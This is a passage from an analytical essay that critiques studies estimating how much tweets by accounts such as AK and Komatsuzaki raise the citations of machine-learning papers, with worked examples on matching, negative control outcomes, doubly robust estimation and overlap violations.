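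The team also did not match papers on when they reached arXiv. The two accounts posted nearly all their papers within a week of the preprint's appearance, so the shared papers were almost all online early. A control from the same conference may have gone online only after acceptance, months later. Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2025), in *Effects of Research Paper Promotion via ArXiv and X*, estimate that posting a preprint early brings computer science papers more citations. Early preprinting, rather than the tweets, may therefore explain some of the gap.

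Quality is the hardest difference to remove when matching papers. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) studied researchers who had ranked their own submissions to a conference from best to worst. The papers they ranked higher went on to get more citations, even among papers with similar review scores and after excluding self-citations. Researchers evidently know things about their papers that reviewers miss, and matching on year, venue and topic won't account for those things either.

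Those authors might also have promoted their favorite papers more. The researchers behind the rankings study argued that publicity at the conference couldn't have produced the difference in citations, because it was already visible within two months of the conference's start. That argument doesn't rule out an effect from posts made months earlier, when many of the papers would have gone online as preprints. If authors promote their best work more, and the people who run sharing accounts notice, those people will end up sharing better papers without having to judge quality themselves.

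Selection could explain the whole gap even if the accounts didn't have great foresight. If citations are spread as before, with about two-thirds of papers within a factor of four of the median, a paper with 24 citations would be at about the 65th percentile of controls with a median of 14. So if AK's typical pick would have reached that percentile without a tweet, the tweets need not have added any citations. For Komatsuzaki, the corresponding figure is the 75th percentile. Someone who reads new preprints every day could plausibly choose papers that well, though that doesn't show that the tweets had no effect.

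Weissburg's team recognized that quality was a problem and used conference review scores to try to correct for it.

### Papers of different ages

Two papers with the same publication year can differ in age by almost 12 months, which is a large difference when papers are only a year or two old. If two papers from 2023 each gain two citations a month, one posted at the start of January will have 24 citations by the end of the year, and one posted at the start of September will have eight. If the January paper were the shared one, it would have three times as many citations as its control only because it was older.

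This happened in the document-processing pair, to the shared paper's disadvantage. Tang and colleagues posted the shared paper as a preprint in December 2022 and presented it at CVPR in 2023. SwinTextSpotter, the control, had already appeared at CVPR in 2022, which gave it a head start of at least six months. The two papers presumably matched on year because the database used the preprint's date.

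Differences in age between a shared paper and its control cancel out across thousands of pairs if both groups are spread over the year in the same way, but not if an account was much more active in some months than in others. If an account posted more and more papers as the year went on, its shared papers would be younger than the controls and the citation gap would be too small. If it posted fewer and fewer, the gap would be too large. Matching by month would have solved this but made some topic matches worse.

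### Traits measured after the post

A researcher who wants to measure the full effect of a post should match papers only on traits that the post could not have changed, because matching on other traits can remove part of the effect. The post may have changed two of the traits used for matching in this study, the author's record and the venue.

Semantic Scholar gives an author's current citation total and h-index, which can be much higher than they were on the day of a tweet. Suppose two doctoral students each have a single paper, and each paper would have ten citations without any post. AK shares the first student's paper, and it reaches 30. The two students may now fall in different bins, which would make the second student's paper ineligible as a control even though it's the ideal one. The shared paper might instead be matched with a third student's only paper, which has 28 citations. The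 measured gap would then be two citations, when the true effect is 20.

This bias makes the visibility effect look too small. It should be worst for new authors, who have few other papers, and for older posts, which have had longer to add to an author's record. One tweet barely changes the citation total of a researcher who already has 20,000. Current totals also partly reflect an author's ability, so using them would remove some of the selection effect too. The gap would then shrink both because some selection was removed and because some of the visibility effect was hidden, and we couldn't tell from the result alone how much each contributed.

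Researchers can avoid the problem by reconstructing each author's record as it stood earlier. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018) compared papers posted to arXiv before acceptance with papers posted after it, and adjusted for the authors' h-index when they wrote each paper.

The accounts also often share a paper before a conference or journal publishes it. Agrawal and colleagues published their hallucination paper in the proceedings of a language-processing conference in March 2024, ten months after the preprint. Weissburg's team retrieved its conference data in January 2024, so it probably recorded the paper's venue as arXiv, and it couldn't account for the later acceptance when matching the paper with the Waterloo preprint.

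A post might also help a paper get into a conference, if reviewers have seen the post and come to think of the paper as important. Acceptance may then bring more citations. Comparing only papers from the same venue would leave those citations out of the estimated effect. It would also compare papers that got in partly through publicity with papers that got in without it, which may well be stronger. Both problems would make the effect of visibility look too small.

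There is some evidence that visibility affects acceptance, but only for certain institutions. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) compared ICLR conference submissions that were on arXiv during review with those that were not, adjusting for review scores. For Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell as a group, being on arXiv was associated with a statistically significant boost of 0.67 points in the paper's model of acceptance. The boosts for the rest of the top ten universities (0.05 points) and for those outside the top ten (0.08 points) were not distinguishable from zero. This suggests that reviewers or committees were responding to famous names, which is another reason to match papers on institution.

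### Other posts and competing papers

Authors and other accounts may also have tweeted about the control papers. The comparison would then understate the effect of promotion relative to no promotion, but it would still be suitable for measuring what a post by AK adds to the attention a paper normally gets.

Extra promotion of the shared papers is a bigger problem. When a company launches a model with a blog post, a demo and a press campaign, the launch will attract accounts that share papers, but the campaign will also bring citations that the comparison would attribute to the tweet. AK also selects papers for Hugging Face's Daily Papers, which began in May 2023, so for the last months of the study the gap may include the effect of being listed there.

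Close topic matching can exaggerate the effect of sharing, because it tends to choose controls that compete with the shared papers for citations. A researcher who needs one reference on whether language models can detect their own hallucinations could cite either Agrawal et al. or Huo et al. If Komatsuzaki's tweet leads 10 researchers to cite Agrawal et al. instead of Huo et al., the citation gap between the two papers grows by 20, although the shared paper has gained only 10 citations.

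## Using review scores to correct for unmeasured differences

*Tweets to Citations* (2024), an earlier version of Weissburg, Arora and colleagues' study, used conference reviewers' scores to correct for differences in quality that matching can miss. It still found a positive effect of sharing. But review scores seem to capture only a small part of what attracts citations, so the correction may have left most of the selection effect in place.

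### A result that a post cannot change

A negative control outcome is one that a post can't affect but the confounders can. Suppose reviewers finished scoring a set of papers in spring and an account shared some of them in summer, too late to change the scores. If the shared papers scored higher than their controls by more than chance would explain, the two groups already differed before the posts, and that difference may also have brought the shared papers extra citations.

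*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper on the method, distinguishes detecting bias from correcting for it. A control outcome can detect bias if it responds to the same hidden factors as the outcome of interest. Subtracting it corrects for the bias only if those factors affect both outcomes by the same amount.

Here is an invented example, in which "highly cited" and "highly scored" mean above the median for all the papers:

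| | Highly cited | Highly scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared papers | 60% | 53% | 7 points |
| Control papers | 40% | 47% | −7 points |
| Gap | 20 points | 6 points | 14 points |

Without a correction, sharing appears to raise a paper's chance of being highly cited by 20 percentage points. But the shared papers were also 6 points more likely to have high review scores, which the posts can't have caused. Subtracting this difference leaves an estimated effect of 14 points.

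Write $Y=1$ for a highly cited paper and $N=1$ for a highly scored one, with 0 otherwise. The corrected estimate is

$$E[Y-N\mid A=1]-E[Y-N\mid A=0],$$

which is the mean of $Y-N$ among shared papers, less the same mean among controls. It equals the average effect on the shared if

$$E[Y(0)\mid A=1]-E[Y(0)\mid A=0]=E[N\mid A=1]-E[N\mid A=0].$$

The correction is accurate only if the selection effect on citations is as large as the gap in scores. If hidden differences accounted for 15 of the 20 points in the example, the true effect would be 5, and the corrected estimate of 14 would be almost three times too large. If they accounted for only 2 points, the true effect would be 18, and the estimate would be too small.

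The calculation is a form of difference-in-differences, a method that usually compares how much two groups change between an earlier and a later date. Here the negative control outcome, the review score, replaces the earlier measurement. Citations before the tweet would be the natural choice, but the two accounts shared nearly all their papers before anyone had cited them. Review scores are a less natural choice because a paper's quality may affect them differently from citations, whereas it probably affects citation counts in two successive years in much the same way.

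### Early preprints and acceptance at ICLR

Weissburg's version of the method comes from Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who asked whether putting a paper on arXiv before the reviewing deadline raised its chance of acceptance at ICLR. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but a reviewer may see them on the preprint. The study was possible because ICLR publishes its decisions on rejected papers.

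The researchers started with 10,297 papers from 2018 to 2022. They matched each of 1,486 early preprints with a submission that wasn't on arXiv by the deadline, using 18 traits, including topic, length, number of figures, the authors' citations and their institutions' recent record at ICLR. Before any correction for hidden differences, the early preprints were about 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted than their matches. But they also gathered about 2.1 times as many citations over three years, which suggested they were better papers.

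Elazar's team used citations as the negative control outcome. They counted a paper as highly cited if its citations were above the 50th, 75th or 90th percentile one, two or three years after it first appeared online, which gave nine versions of the correction. They measured from the first appearance so that early preprints wouldn't benefit from having been online longer. The corrected effect on acceptance was below 4 points in seven of the nine versions and statistically insignificant in four. They put most weight on three-year citations and the higher thresholds, where the estimates were −2.6 and 2.2 points, neither of them significant.

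This correction works only if early posting doesn't itself bring citations. Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020) cite an earlier finding that papers posted to arXiv before acceptance had 65% more citations in the following year than papers posted after acceptance. Elazar and colleagues reply that the earlier study didn't account for paper quality and counted citations by calendar year. They also doubt that "flag-planting", or posting early to claim credit for an idea, is common enough to matter, but they concede that they can't check their assumption.

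If early posting does bring citations, as Bagchi and colleagues estimate, Elazar's correction subtracted too much, and the true effect on acceptance is larger than the corrected estimates. Acceptance probably brings citations too. If so, any boost that early posting gives to acceptance would also raise citations, and the correction would remove part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

### The estimates for AK and Komatsuzaki

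Weissburg and colleagues reversed the roles of citations and review scores, making citations the outcome and scores the control. They pooled both accounts' papers and set thresholds for citations and scores at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. Only 939 of the 7,222 unique pairs (13%) had review scores for both papers. The scores came from eight major machine-learning conferences.

These are the effects before the correction. The percentages in the last two columns follow from the gaps if the thresholds came from shared and control papers together:

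| Citation threshold | Unadjusted effect (95% interval) | Shared papers above it | Controls above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 19 points (15 to 24) | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| 75th percentile | 16 points (13 to 20) | 33% | 17% |
| 90th percentile | 9 points (6 to 12) | 14.5% | 5.5% |

The intervals are about as wide as 939 pairs would give. With all 7,222 pairs, the margin at the median would be under 2 points either way, not 4 or 5. The estimates therefore seem to describe conference papers with public review scores, not everything the accounts shared. The team found no significant difference in citations between this subset and the full dataset, though such a test can miss a moderate difference.

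The corrected effects were smaller than the unadjusted ones, but every 95% interval still excluded zero. The team took the reduction as a sign that the correction had removed some hidden confounding.

Shared papers were about 1.5 times as likely as controls to be in the top half and 2.6 times as likely to be in the top tenth, so the relative difference was larger at the higher threshold. The study concluded that sharing helps most at the lower thresholds because the absolute difference falls from 19 percentage points to 9. But only a tenth of papers can be above the 90th percentile, so the difference there couldn't exceed 20 points even if all of those papers had been shared.

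The figures are close to what we would expect if shared papers had 1.9 times as many citations at every level. In that case, if citations follow the same bell curve as in the earlier calculations, the three gaps would be about 19, 15 and 8 points.

The choice of score threshold matters for a similar reason. In the invented example, the 6-point gap in scores at the median would be about 3 points at the 90th percentile. Subtracting the score gap from a 9-point citation gap therefore leaves 3 points with the median as the threshold and about 6 with the 90th percentile, for the same papers and reviews.

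### What has to be true

Weissburg and colleagues took five assumptions from Elazar's study:

| Assumption | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| Ignorability | The measured traits and the hidden factors together include every confounder. |
| Positivity, or overlap | Papers of every kind had some chance of being shared and some chance of not being shared. |
| Consistency | The citations that a shared paper actually received are the ones it would receive if shared, and likewise for unshared papers. |
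| Negative control | Posts don't change review scores. |
| Additive equi-confounding | A hidden factor that adds ten points to a paper's chance of being highly cited also adds ten points to its chance of being highly scored. |

Ignorability is a weak assumption here, because the hidden factors can include anything. Consistency is reasonable if "shared" means roughly the same thing for each paper, although a bare link and an enthusiastic summary may have different effects. The argument depends mainly on the last two assumptions.

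### What review scores miss

Equi-confounding is doubtful for a laboratory's fame. Readers see who wrote a paper, but reviewers at these conferences usually aren't supposed to know. *An Open Review of OpenReview* found no meaningful trend between a university's rank and the average scores of its ICLR papers. If a famous name attracts posts and citations but leaves scores unchanged, neither the matching nor subtracting the gap in scores removes the resulting bias.

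Mishkin and colleagues describe an idea that readers received very differently in two papers. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed an activation function, a formula that a neural network applies to its internal signals, but ICLR rejected their paper. A Google team proposed the same function the next year under the name Swish, and it became popular while the original paper went largely unnoticed. The Google paper may have been more persuasive for other reasons, so the example doesn't prove that fame made the difference.

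Usefulness can also affect citations without affecting scores. ICLR rejected SqueezeNet, a compact image-recognition network, on the grounds that its novelty was "very limited", even though it already had more than 100 citations. By 2020 it had almost 3,000. An account that is good at spotting tools people will use would pick more papers like this one, and adjusting for review scores wouldn't correct for that. Hype could have the same effect, if a fashionable topic excites readers more than reviewers.

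*An Open Review of OpenReview* examined this more systematically and found a rank correlation of 0.46 between average scores and citation rates among papers submitted to ICLR in 2020. Much of this correlation arose because accepted papers had higher scores and also got more exposure. The correlation was 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. It was close to zero among papers selected for talks, though there were only 155 of them. The citation counts were all early, and scores might predict long-run citations better.

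Reviewers also disagree a great deal. When the same researchers simulated a second round of reviewing for ICLR 2020, only 66% of the accepted papers were accepted again. This random disagreement makes any real difference in quality between shared papers and controls harder to detect from their scores. Because matching required the same venue, both papers in most pairs were probably accepted by the same conference, which leaves less room for their scores to differ.

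A weak correlation between review scores and citation potential limits how much bias the correction can remove. Suppose the tweets had no effect, and the whole 19-point gap at the median arose because the accounts picked papers with more citation potential. If potential and scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2, the shared papers would be only about 4 points more likely than controls to have above-median review scores. Subtracting 4 from 19 would still leave an apparent effect of 15 points.

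Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores of shared papers and controls with three statistical tests and found no significant difference, with p-values above 0.2. They concluded that matching had effectively controlled for quality. Under the assumptions just described, however, a standard rank test on 939 pairs would give a p-value above 0.2 about a quarter of the time even if selection explained the whole citation gap, and more than half the time if it explained half the gap. The similar scores are therefore some evidence that the accounts' preference for better papers doesn't explain the whole gap, but hardly any evidence that it plays no part. The evidence is weaker still if the accounts look for qualities that reviewers overlook.

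The team's two conclusions are also hard to reconcile. It used the similar scores to argue that matching had dealt with quality, and the reduced estimates to argue that the correction had dealt with something more. But the correction only subtracts the gap in scores, so when that gap is close to zero, there is little to subtract, whether the hidden differences are small or the scores don't reflect them. In Elazar's study, by contrast, the two groups differed greatly on the control outcome.

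### Whether reviewers saw the posts

The other crucial assumption is that tweets don't affect review scores. AK and Komatsuzaki usually tweeted a paper within a week after it appeared on arXiv, and authors often upload papers around the time they submit them to a conference, so a reviewer could easily have seen the tweet before writing the review. If tweets raised scores, the gap in scores would include part of their effect, and subtracting it would make the estimate too small. If reviewers gave lower scores to papers that seemed overhyped, the estimate would be too large.

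*An Open Review of OpenReview* adjusted for review scores, so the 0.67-point boost it found for preprints from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell must have come in the final decisions, which area chairs make after the reviews. The boost therefore doesn't show that visibility changes scores.

The 0.67 figure may also be too high. The researchers singled out these three universities after finding they had an unusual advantage in the same year's decisions, and picking the most striking cases tends to exaggerate an effect. Their model for the top ten universities as a whole implies a boost of about 0.28 points.

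Elazar and colleagues found no sign that prestigious institutions gained more from early posting. In one set of estimates, made before the correction, the gain was 2.4 points for the top ten institutions and about 12 points for the rest, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

Mishkin and colleagues summarize another ICLR study, by Bharadhwaj and others, in which releasing a preprint was associated with a chance of acceptance up to 5 percentage points higher for most authors and 3 points lower for complete unknowns. Mishkin and colleagues consider shifts of this size trivial beside the randomness of peer review. That's a fair point for an author deciding what to do with one paper, but it is less reassuring in a study of hundreds of pairs, where a consistent shift remains after random disagreements largely average out.

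All this evidence is about preprints, and a tweet from a large account may reach many more reviewers than an arXiv listing does. However, the similar scores of shared papers and controls suggest that the tweets had no large effect on reviewers. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, explains that opposing biases can cancel and make a control outcome appear unbiased. Here, that would mean that the accounts chose papers that reviewers would otherwise have scored lower, and that the tweets raised their scores to match the controls. This could happen if the accounts preferred impressive demos to careful theory, but it seems less likely than the tweets having only a small effect on reviewers.

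One way to test the assumption is to keep only papers that the accounts shared after the reviews were complete, because those tweets couldn't have influenced the scores. But ICLR's reviews are public, so an account could have chosen some of these papers because they scored well. *Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference methods for comparative effectiveness research* explains that difference-in-differences also requires that the earlier measurement (here, the review score) doesn't directly influence who gets the treatment (here, the tweet). Keeping only these papers could therefore introduce a new bias.

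Weissburg and colleagues defend review scores because quality, contribution and the authors' experience affect both scores and citations, and because scores didn't differ significantly between shared papers and controls. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that scores are a good control outcome, because a good one would have differed between the groups if hidden confounders had made the shared papers more citable. The researchers invite others to substitute a better control outcome, and acknowledge that their causal estimates depend on the assumptions. They write that without a randomized trial they "cannot conclusively determine" whether the accounts' activity produced the pattern.

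## Regression estimates across 18,000 computer science papers

Weissburg's correction relied on 939 pairs of papers and concerned two prominent accounts. Bagchi and colleagues used far more data to estimate how many citations a computer science paper gains if anyone tweets about it. They estimated a gain of about 44 over five years, which is large for papers that averaged 71. The estimate is hard to trust because the adjustment used information that exists only for papers with tweets.

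### The papers and the tweets

Bagchi, Malmi and Grabowicz (2024) first released the study as a preprint about computer science. The version that appeared in June 2025 at ICWSM, a social media research conference, added physics publications, which made up nearly all of the more than half a million it covered.

For computer science, the team combined citations from Semantic Scholar, posting dates from arXiv, conference dates from the website WikiCFP, and tweets from Altmetric and X. The combined dataset covered 18,113 papers that had appeared both on arXiv and at a conference. Of these, 13,564 had at least one tweet and 2,929 had none. Altmetric had no information about the other 1,620, so the team left them out of the tweet analysis.

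The researchers counted each paper's citations for five years after it first appeared, whether on arXiv or at the conference. Their citation data ended in 2022, so they could only analyze papers from 2017 or earlier. Most of the conferences were prestigious, and the researchers expect smaller effects at less prestigious ones.

A paper counted as tweeted if anyone had tweeted it at least once. Many of those tweets probably came from bots, which also posted most of the arXiv tweets that Guandalino and colleagues examined. The untweeted papers are therefore ones that no bot had tweeted, perhaps because they were older or in a category that no bot covered.

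The tweet could also come at any time, though Bagchi's team assumed that it usually came right after publication, as Eysenbach had found for one medical journal. The papers span 34 years, so some predate Twitter's launch in 2006. Any tweet about a 1999 paper, for example, came after its five-year citation count was complete. There are probably few such papers, since computer scientists rarely used arXiv then, but any citation gap they contribute must come from selection.

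### One model for tweets and one for citations

The study used doubly robust estimation, which combines two ways of adjusting for differences between papers. As before, $A=1$ for a tweeted paper and $A=0$ for an untweeted one, $Y$ is the paper's citations, and $X$ is its measured traits.

A citation model predicts how many citations a paper with traits $X$ would get with a tweet, $m_1(X)$, and without one, $m_0(X)$. Standardization estimates the effect of a tweet by averaging the difference between the two predictions over all papers. The estimate is inaccurate if the model incorrectly describes how traits relate to citations.

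A treatment model instead predicts $e(X)$, the probability that a paper with those traits gets a tweet, also called its propensity score. Researchers can then give more weight to papers whose treatment was unlikely given their traits. An untweeted paper on a topic where 80% of papers get tweets counts five times, because it represents itself and four tweeted papers. This approach gives wrong estimates if the predicted probabilities are wrong.

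Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, give the standard way to combine the two:

$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_1(X_i)-m_0(X_i)+\frac{A_i\,(Y_i-m_1(X_i))}{e(X_i)}-\frac{(1-A_i)\,(Y_i-m_0(X_i))}{1-e(X_i)}\right].$$

The first two terms are the citation model's estimate. The other two correct that estimate using the model's errors in predicting the papers' actual citations, weighted with the treatment model.

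An invented example with 20 papers shows how the correction works. A tweet adds exactly five citations to every paper, but fashionable topics attract both more tweets and more citations:

| Kind of paper | Number | Citations each |
|---|---|---|
| Fashionable, tweeted | 8 | 25 |
| Fashionable, not tweeted | 2 | 20 |
| Niche, tweeted | 2 | 15 |
| Niche, not tweeted | 8 | 10 |

Tweeted papers average 23 citations and untweeted ones 12. Suppose the citation model ignores topic and predicts these averages. It then estimates the effect of a tweet as the raw gap of 11 citations, which is six too high. Suppose also that the treatment model correctly gives fashionable papers an 80% chance of a tweet and niche papers a 20% chance. The two niche papers with tweets each have eight fewer citations than predicted, and their errors are multiplied by five, the inverse of 20%. Adding up all the weighted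 errors and dividing by the 20 papers gives a correction of −6, which lowers the estimate to 5.

Suppose the citation model is right and the treatment model wrongly gives every paper a 50% chance of being promoted. The citation model has no errors to weight, so the estimate is again 5. If both models ignore topic, the corrections cancel and the estimate stays at 11.

The bias generally depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it disappears if either error is zero but can be large when both models are wrong. Zhang and colleagues quote the statistician Peng Ding's warning that the estimator is then "possibly doubly fragile".

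Double robustness doesn't help with an unmeasured confounder. If the data didn't record topic, neither model could include it, and the estimate would be 11 however sophisticated the models were. Zhang and colleagues assume throughout their review that researchers have measured every relevant confounder.

Bagchi's team adjusted for the citations and h-index of the first author and of the most cited author, the number of authors, the conference and its rating, the research area and the publication date. When estimating the effect of tweets, they also adjusted for whether the authors had posted the paper to arXiv early and whether they had revised it there. The conference and its rating served as proxies for paper quality. The team did not adjust for review scores, institutions or code release, which could all matter for the reasons already given.

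For their main estimates, the researchers used targeted maximum likelihood estimation, a doubly robust method. It uses the treatment model to adjust the citation model's predictions, rather than adding a separate correction at the end. They fitted both models with combinations of machine-learning methods, which can capture complicated relationships without anyone specifying them in advance.

### The estimates

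The table gives the number of citations gained over five years in computer science, with 95% margins:

| Practice | Doubly robust estimate | Standardization |
|---|---|---|
| Any tweet | 44.4 ± 8.0 | 11.9 ± 1.9 |
| A tweet by an author | 28.4 ± 11.2 | 14.8 ± 8.9 |
| Posting early to arXiv | 21.1 ± 17.4 | 9.0 ± 3.7 |
| Revising the paper on arXiv | 18.4 ± 17.6 | 12.0 ± 3.6 |

These are average effects across all the papers, not just the shared ones. The distinction matters less than usual in the tweet analysis because 82% of its papers had tweets.

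The two estimates imply very different effects for a tweet. If a tweet added 44.4 citations to a paper, the average without tweets would be about 34, and a tweet would more than double it. If it added 11.9, the average without tweets would be about 61, and a tweet would raise it by a fifth. Bagchi and colleagues give the 44.4 estimate in their abstract.

The estimate for authors' tweets compares papers that an author tweeted about with papers that only other people tweeted about. The researchers identified 1,344 papers in the first group by matching authors' names to X profiles, and 94% of the matches they checked were correct. They report that an author first tweeted about 99% of these papers on the day of the arXiv submission. That percentage is surprisingly high because arXiv often doesn't make a paper public until the next day. It may reflect how the dates were recorded.

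The researchers also looked at "highly influential" citations, which Semantic Scholar's software identifies using the section a citation appears in, the wording around it, and other factors. A tweet added 7.6 ± 1.6 of these citations, or 73% of their average of 10.4, compared with 63% for all citations. They had expected promotion to affect highly influential citations less.

Tweets may bring in readers who build on the paper, as well as people who just need something to cite in an introduction. But papers that are more useful to begin with would also get more citations of both kinds, so a selection effect would produce much the same result.

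### Growth over time and the comparison with physics

The estimated effect of a tweet is small at first and grows for several years. These are the extra citations in each separate year:

| Year after publication | Any tweet | Early arXiv posting | Revision on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Third | 9.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 13.9 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
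| Fifth | 14.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |

Bagchi and colleagues explain the growth by word of mouth. A few people see the tweet and cite the paper, then some of their readers find it in the references and cite it too. An early advantage could then grow long after people have forgotten the tweet. If this is right, trials that follow papers for only a year would miss most of the effect.

We would also see this growth if tweeted papers were simply better. Suppose an ordinary paper gets 2, 6, 12, 16 and 16 citations in its first five years, and a better one gets twice as many every year. The gap between them grows from 2 to 16 citations a year, even if tweets have no effect. Citations to computer science papers tend to rise over the first few years, so any constant percentage advantage will look like an accumulating one.

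The other two columns support this simpler explanation. Tweeting about a paper, posting it early and revising it are very different actions, yet the first two years account for 14 to 17% of the total in all three cases. The shared pattern probably reflects when computer science papers collect citations more than how tweets work.

For authors' tweets, the estimates are 1.1 extra citations in each of the first two years, then 1.9, 4.3 and 13.5 in the next three. It's hard to see why more than half of the effect would come in the fifth year, even if word of mouth builds slowly. A few very highly cited papers or an unstable estimate seem more likely explanations.

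In physics, the doubly robust estimates were 6.9 ± 3.5 extra citations for a tweet, 3.9 ± 1.1 for early posting and 4.3 ± 0.9 for revisions. Physics papers have fewer citations than computer science papers, about 25 on average, judging by the percentages in the study. A tweet's estimated effect was a little over a quarter of the average in physics and almost two-thirds in computer science. With standardization, it was 8% in physics and 16% in computer science. The effect in physics also stayed between about one and two citations a year instead of growing.

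Bagchi and colleagues infer that word of mouth plays a bigger role in computer science than in physics, because the relative effects in computer science are larger and grew over time, and its citation counts are less predictable. This is plausible, since computer science moves quickly and its researchers talk a great deal online. But by one measure in the study, citation counts are about equally predictable in the two fields. The citation models explained 14 to 26% of the variation among new papers in computer science and 17 to 24% in physics.

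The comparison also doesn't separate several differences between the fields. The computer science papers came from conferences and the physics papers from journals. Physicists may use X less, which would weaken the visibility effect, or tweet less selectively, which would weaken the selection effect. Either would lower the physics estimate.

### Controls that only tweeted papers can have

There appears to be no published critique of the tweeting estimate, so the objections below are inferences from the study's list of controls and reported statistics.

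To account for differences in audience size when estimating the effect of a tweet, Bagchi's team controlled for the total number of followers of everyone who tweeted about the paper. They also controlled for whether an author tweeted about it and whether an "aggregator" (an account that tweeted about more than one paper every ten days) did. But all three controls are zero for every untweeted paper.

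Adjusting for a trait means comparing papers that have the same value of it. A paper whose tweeters have 20,000 followers in total would have to be compared with an untweeted paper whose tweeters also have 20,000 followers, which is impossible because an untweeted paper has no tweeters. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference, calls this a deterministic violation of overlap, as opposed to one that arises by chance in a small sample. It states that the causal effect is undefined in such cases.

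Software will still produce a number, by guessing. Here are five invented papers, with two guesses about how many citations the tweeted ones would have had without tweets:

| Paper | Followers of tweeters | Actual citations | Without tweets, guess 1 | Without tweets, guess 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tweeted) | 30,000 | 70 | 25 | 55 |
| B (tweeted) | 20,000 | 60 | 25 | 45 |
| C (tweeted) | 10,000 | 50 | 25 | 35 |
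| D (not tweeted) | 0 | 30 | | |
| E (not tweeted) | 0 | 20 | | |

Papers D and E average 25 citations. Guess 1 is that papers A, B and C would also have had 25 without tweets, so the tweets added an average of 35. Guess 2 is that accounts with more followers pick papers that would have had more citations anyway, ten more for every 10,000 followers, so the tweets added an average of 15.

Both guesses fit papers D and E equally well, and more untweeted papers wouldn't help us choose between them, because all of those papers would have zero followers. The whole relation between followers and citations is a visibility effect under guess 1 and a selection effect under guess 2. The adjustment therefore can't separate the two effects without assuming the answer.

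The follower total is also part of how a tweet works. A tweet to 20,000 people raises a paper's visibility more than a tweet to 20, so controlling for the follower total removes some of the effect the study was meant to measure. It would make more sense to compare tweeted papers by audience size.

The estimate for authors' tweets has a similar flaw. It adjusts for the authors' followers on X, but the team looked for authors' accounts only among people who had tweeted about each paper. If no author tweeted, the follower total would be zero, however many followers the authors had.

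### When the treatment model predicts too well

Overlap requires $0<e(x)<1$ for every combination of traits in the comparison. Reliable estimates usually require these probabilities to stay some distance from 0 and 1, which *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) calls strict overlap.

Bagchi and colleagues report the AUC of each treatment model. For tweets, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen tweeted paper a higher chance of having a tweet than a randomly chosen untweeted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.77 for early posting and 0.73 for revisions, but 0.97 for tweets and 0.99 for authors' tweets.

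A high AUC means that the treatment model predicts well which papers were tweeted, but also that tweeted and untweeted papers hardly resemble each other on the measured traits, so few of them can serve as each other's controls. We would also expect a high AUC when the model's inputs include follower totals, because any paper with a total above zero must have been tweeted.

The AUC may have fallen short of 1 because some tweets or accounts had disappeared by the time the team looked them up, leaving some tweeted papers with a follower total of zero. If follower totals alone separated the tweeted papers from the untweeted ones, an AUC of 0.97 would mean that about 6% of the tweeted papers, or roughly 800, had a recorded total of zero. The other 94% would have no untweeted counterparts.

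Probabilities near 0 or 1 make an estimate unstable even when no comparison is impossible. Suppose that 98 of 100 similar papers have tweets. The two untweeted papers each get a weight of 50 and together represent all 100. If they have 30 and 40 citations, the estimated average without tweets is 35. If the second paper had only 10, that average would fall to 20, and the apparent effect of a tweet would rise by 15 citations.

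Researchers often cap the probabilities, for example at 5% and 95%, so that no paper counts more than 20 times. Zhang and colleagues explain that this makes estimates steadier but adds some bias. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for a binary treatment*, a tutorial on the method that Bagchi's team used, says that the method performs better than the standard doubly robust formula when overlap nearly fails. However, no method can match a paper whose tweeters have 20,000 followers to an untweeted paper on follower count, because an untweeted paper has no tweeters.

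*A framework for causal inference* (2020) says there is no point in estimating an average effect for the whole population when overlap fails, because the answer would come purely from extrapolation. It recommends comparing the groups only in the region where they overlap, though the result then describes only those cases. Doing this for tweets would require dropping the three impossible controls first.

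*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that adding more controls usually makes it more plausible that the groups are comparable, but less plausible that they overlap, because the treatment becomes easier to predict. Controlling for an author's record or a paper's topic would be worth the reduced overlap, since these can help explain why some papers would be cited more anyway. Controlling for the follower total of a paper's tweeters is not worth it, because that total largely describes the treatment.

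The study's two estimates for tweets also suggest that the overlap problem affected the results. Standardization gave 11.9 citations (95% interval 10 to 14), while the doubly robust method gave 44.4 (36 to 52). For each of the other three practices, the two methods' intervals overlap. If both methods started from similar citation models, nearly three-quarters of the 44.4 came from the doubly robust method's treatment-model step, which is the step most affected when overlap fails.

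The estimate of 11.9 could still be too low or too high. Standardization changes a paper from untweeted to tweeted but holds its follower total fixed, so if followers account for most of the difference in the citation model, little is left for the tweet itself and the estimate will be too low. Unmeasured quality would make it too high. We can't tell which error is larger, and the margin of 1.9 covers neither because it reflects only chance.

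Repeating the analysis without the three controls would be a useful check. The researchers released their data on authors, citations and dates, but repeating the tweet analysis would also require proprietary data from Altmetric.

### Early posting as a rival explanation

As in Weissburg's matched comparison, early posting may explain part of the gap between tweeted and untweeted papers, because papers that go online early have more time to attract tweets.

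The 65% advantage that Elazar's team questioned comes from *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints*, by Feldman, Lo and Ammar. They studied 4,392 papers accepted at 16 leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016, all of them on arXiv. Because acceptance dates weren't always available, they used 28 days after the submission deadline as the cutoff between early and late posting.

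The study counted citations in the calendar year after the conference. Simple models of counts assume that the variance equals the mean, so if papers averaged 16 citations, about two-thirds of them would have between 12 and 20. Real citation counts are far more spread out, which statisticians call overdispersion, and a model that ignores it gives error margins that are much too small. Feldman's team used a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra spread:

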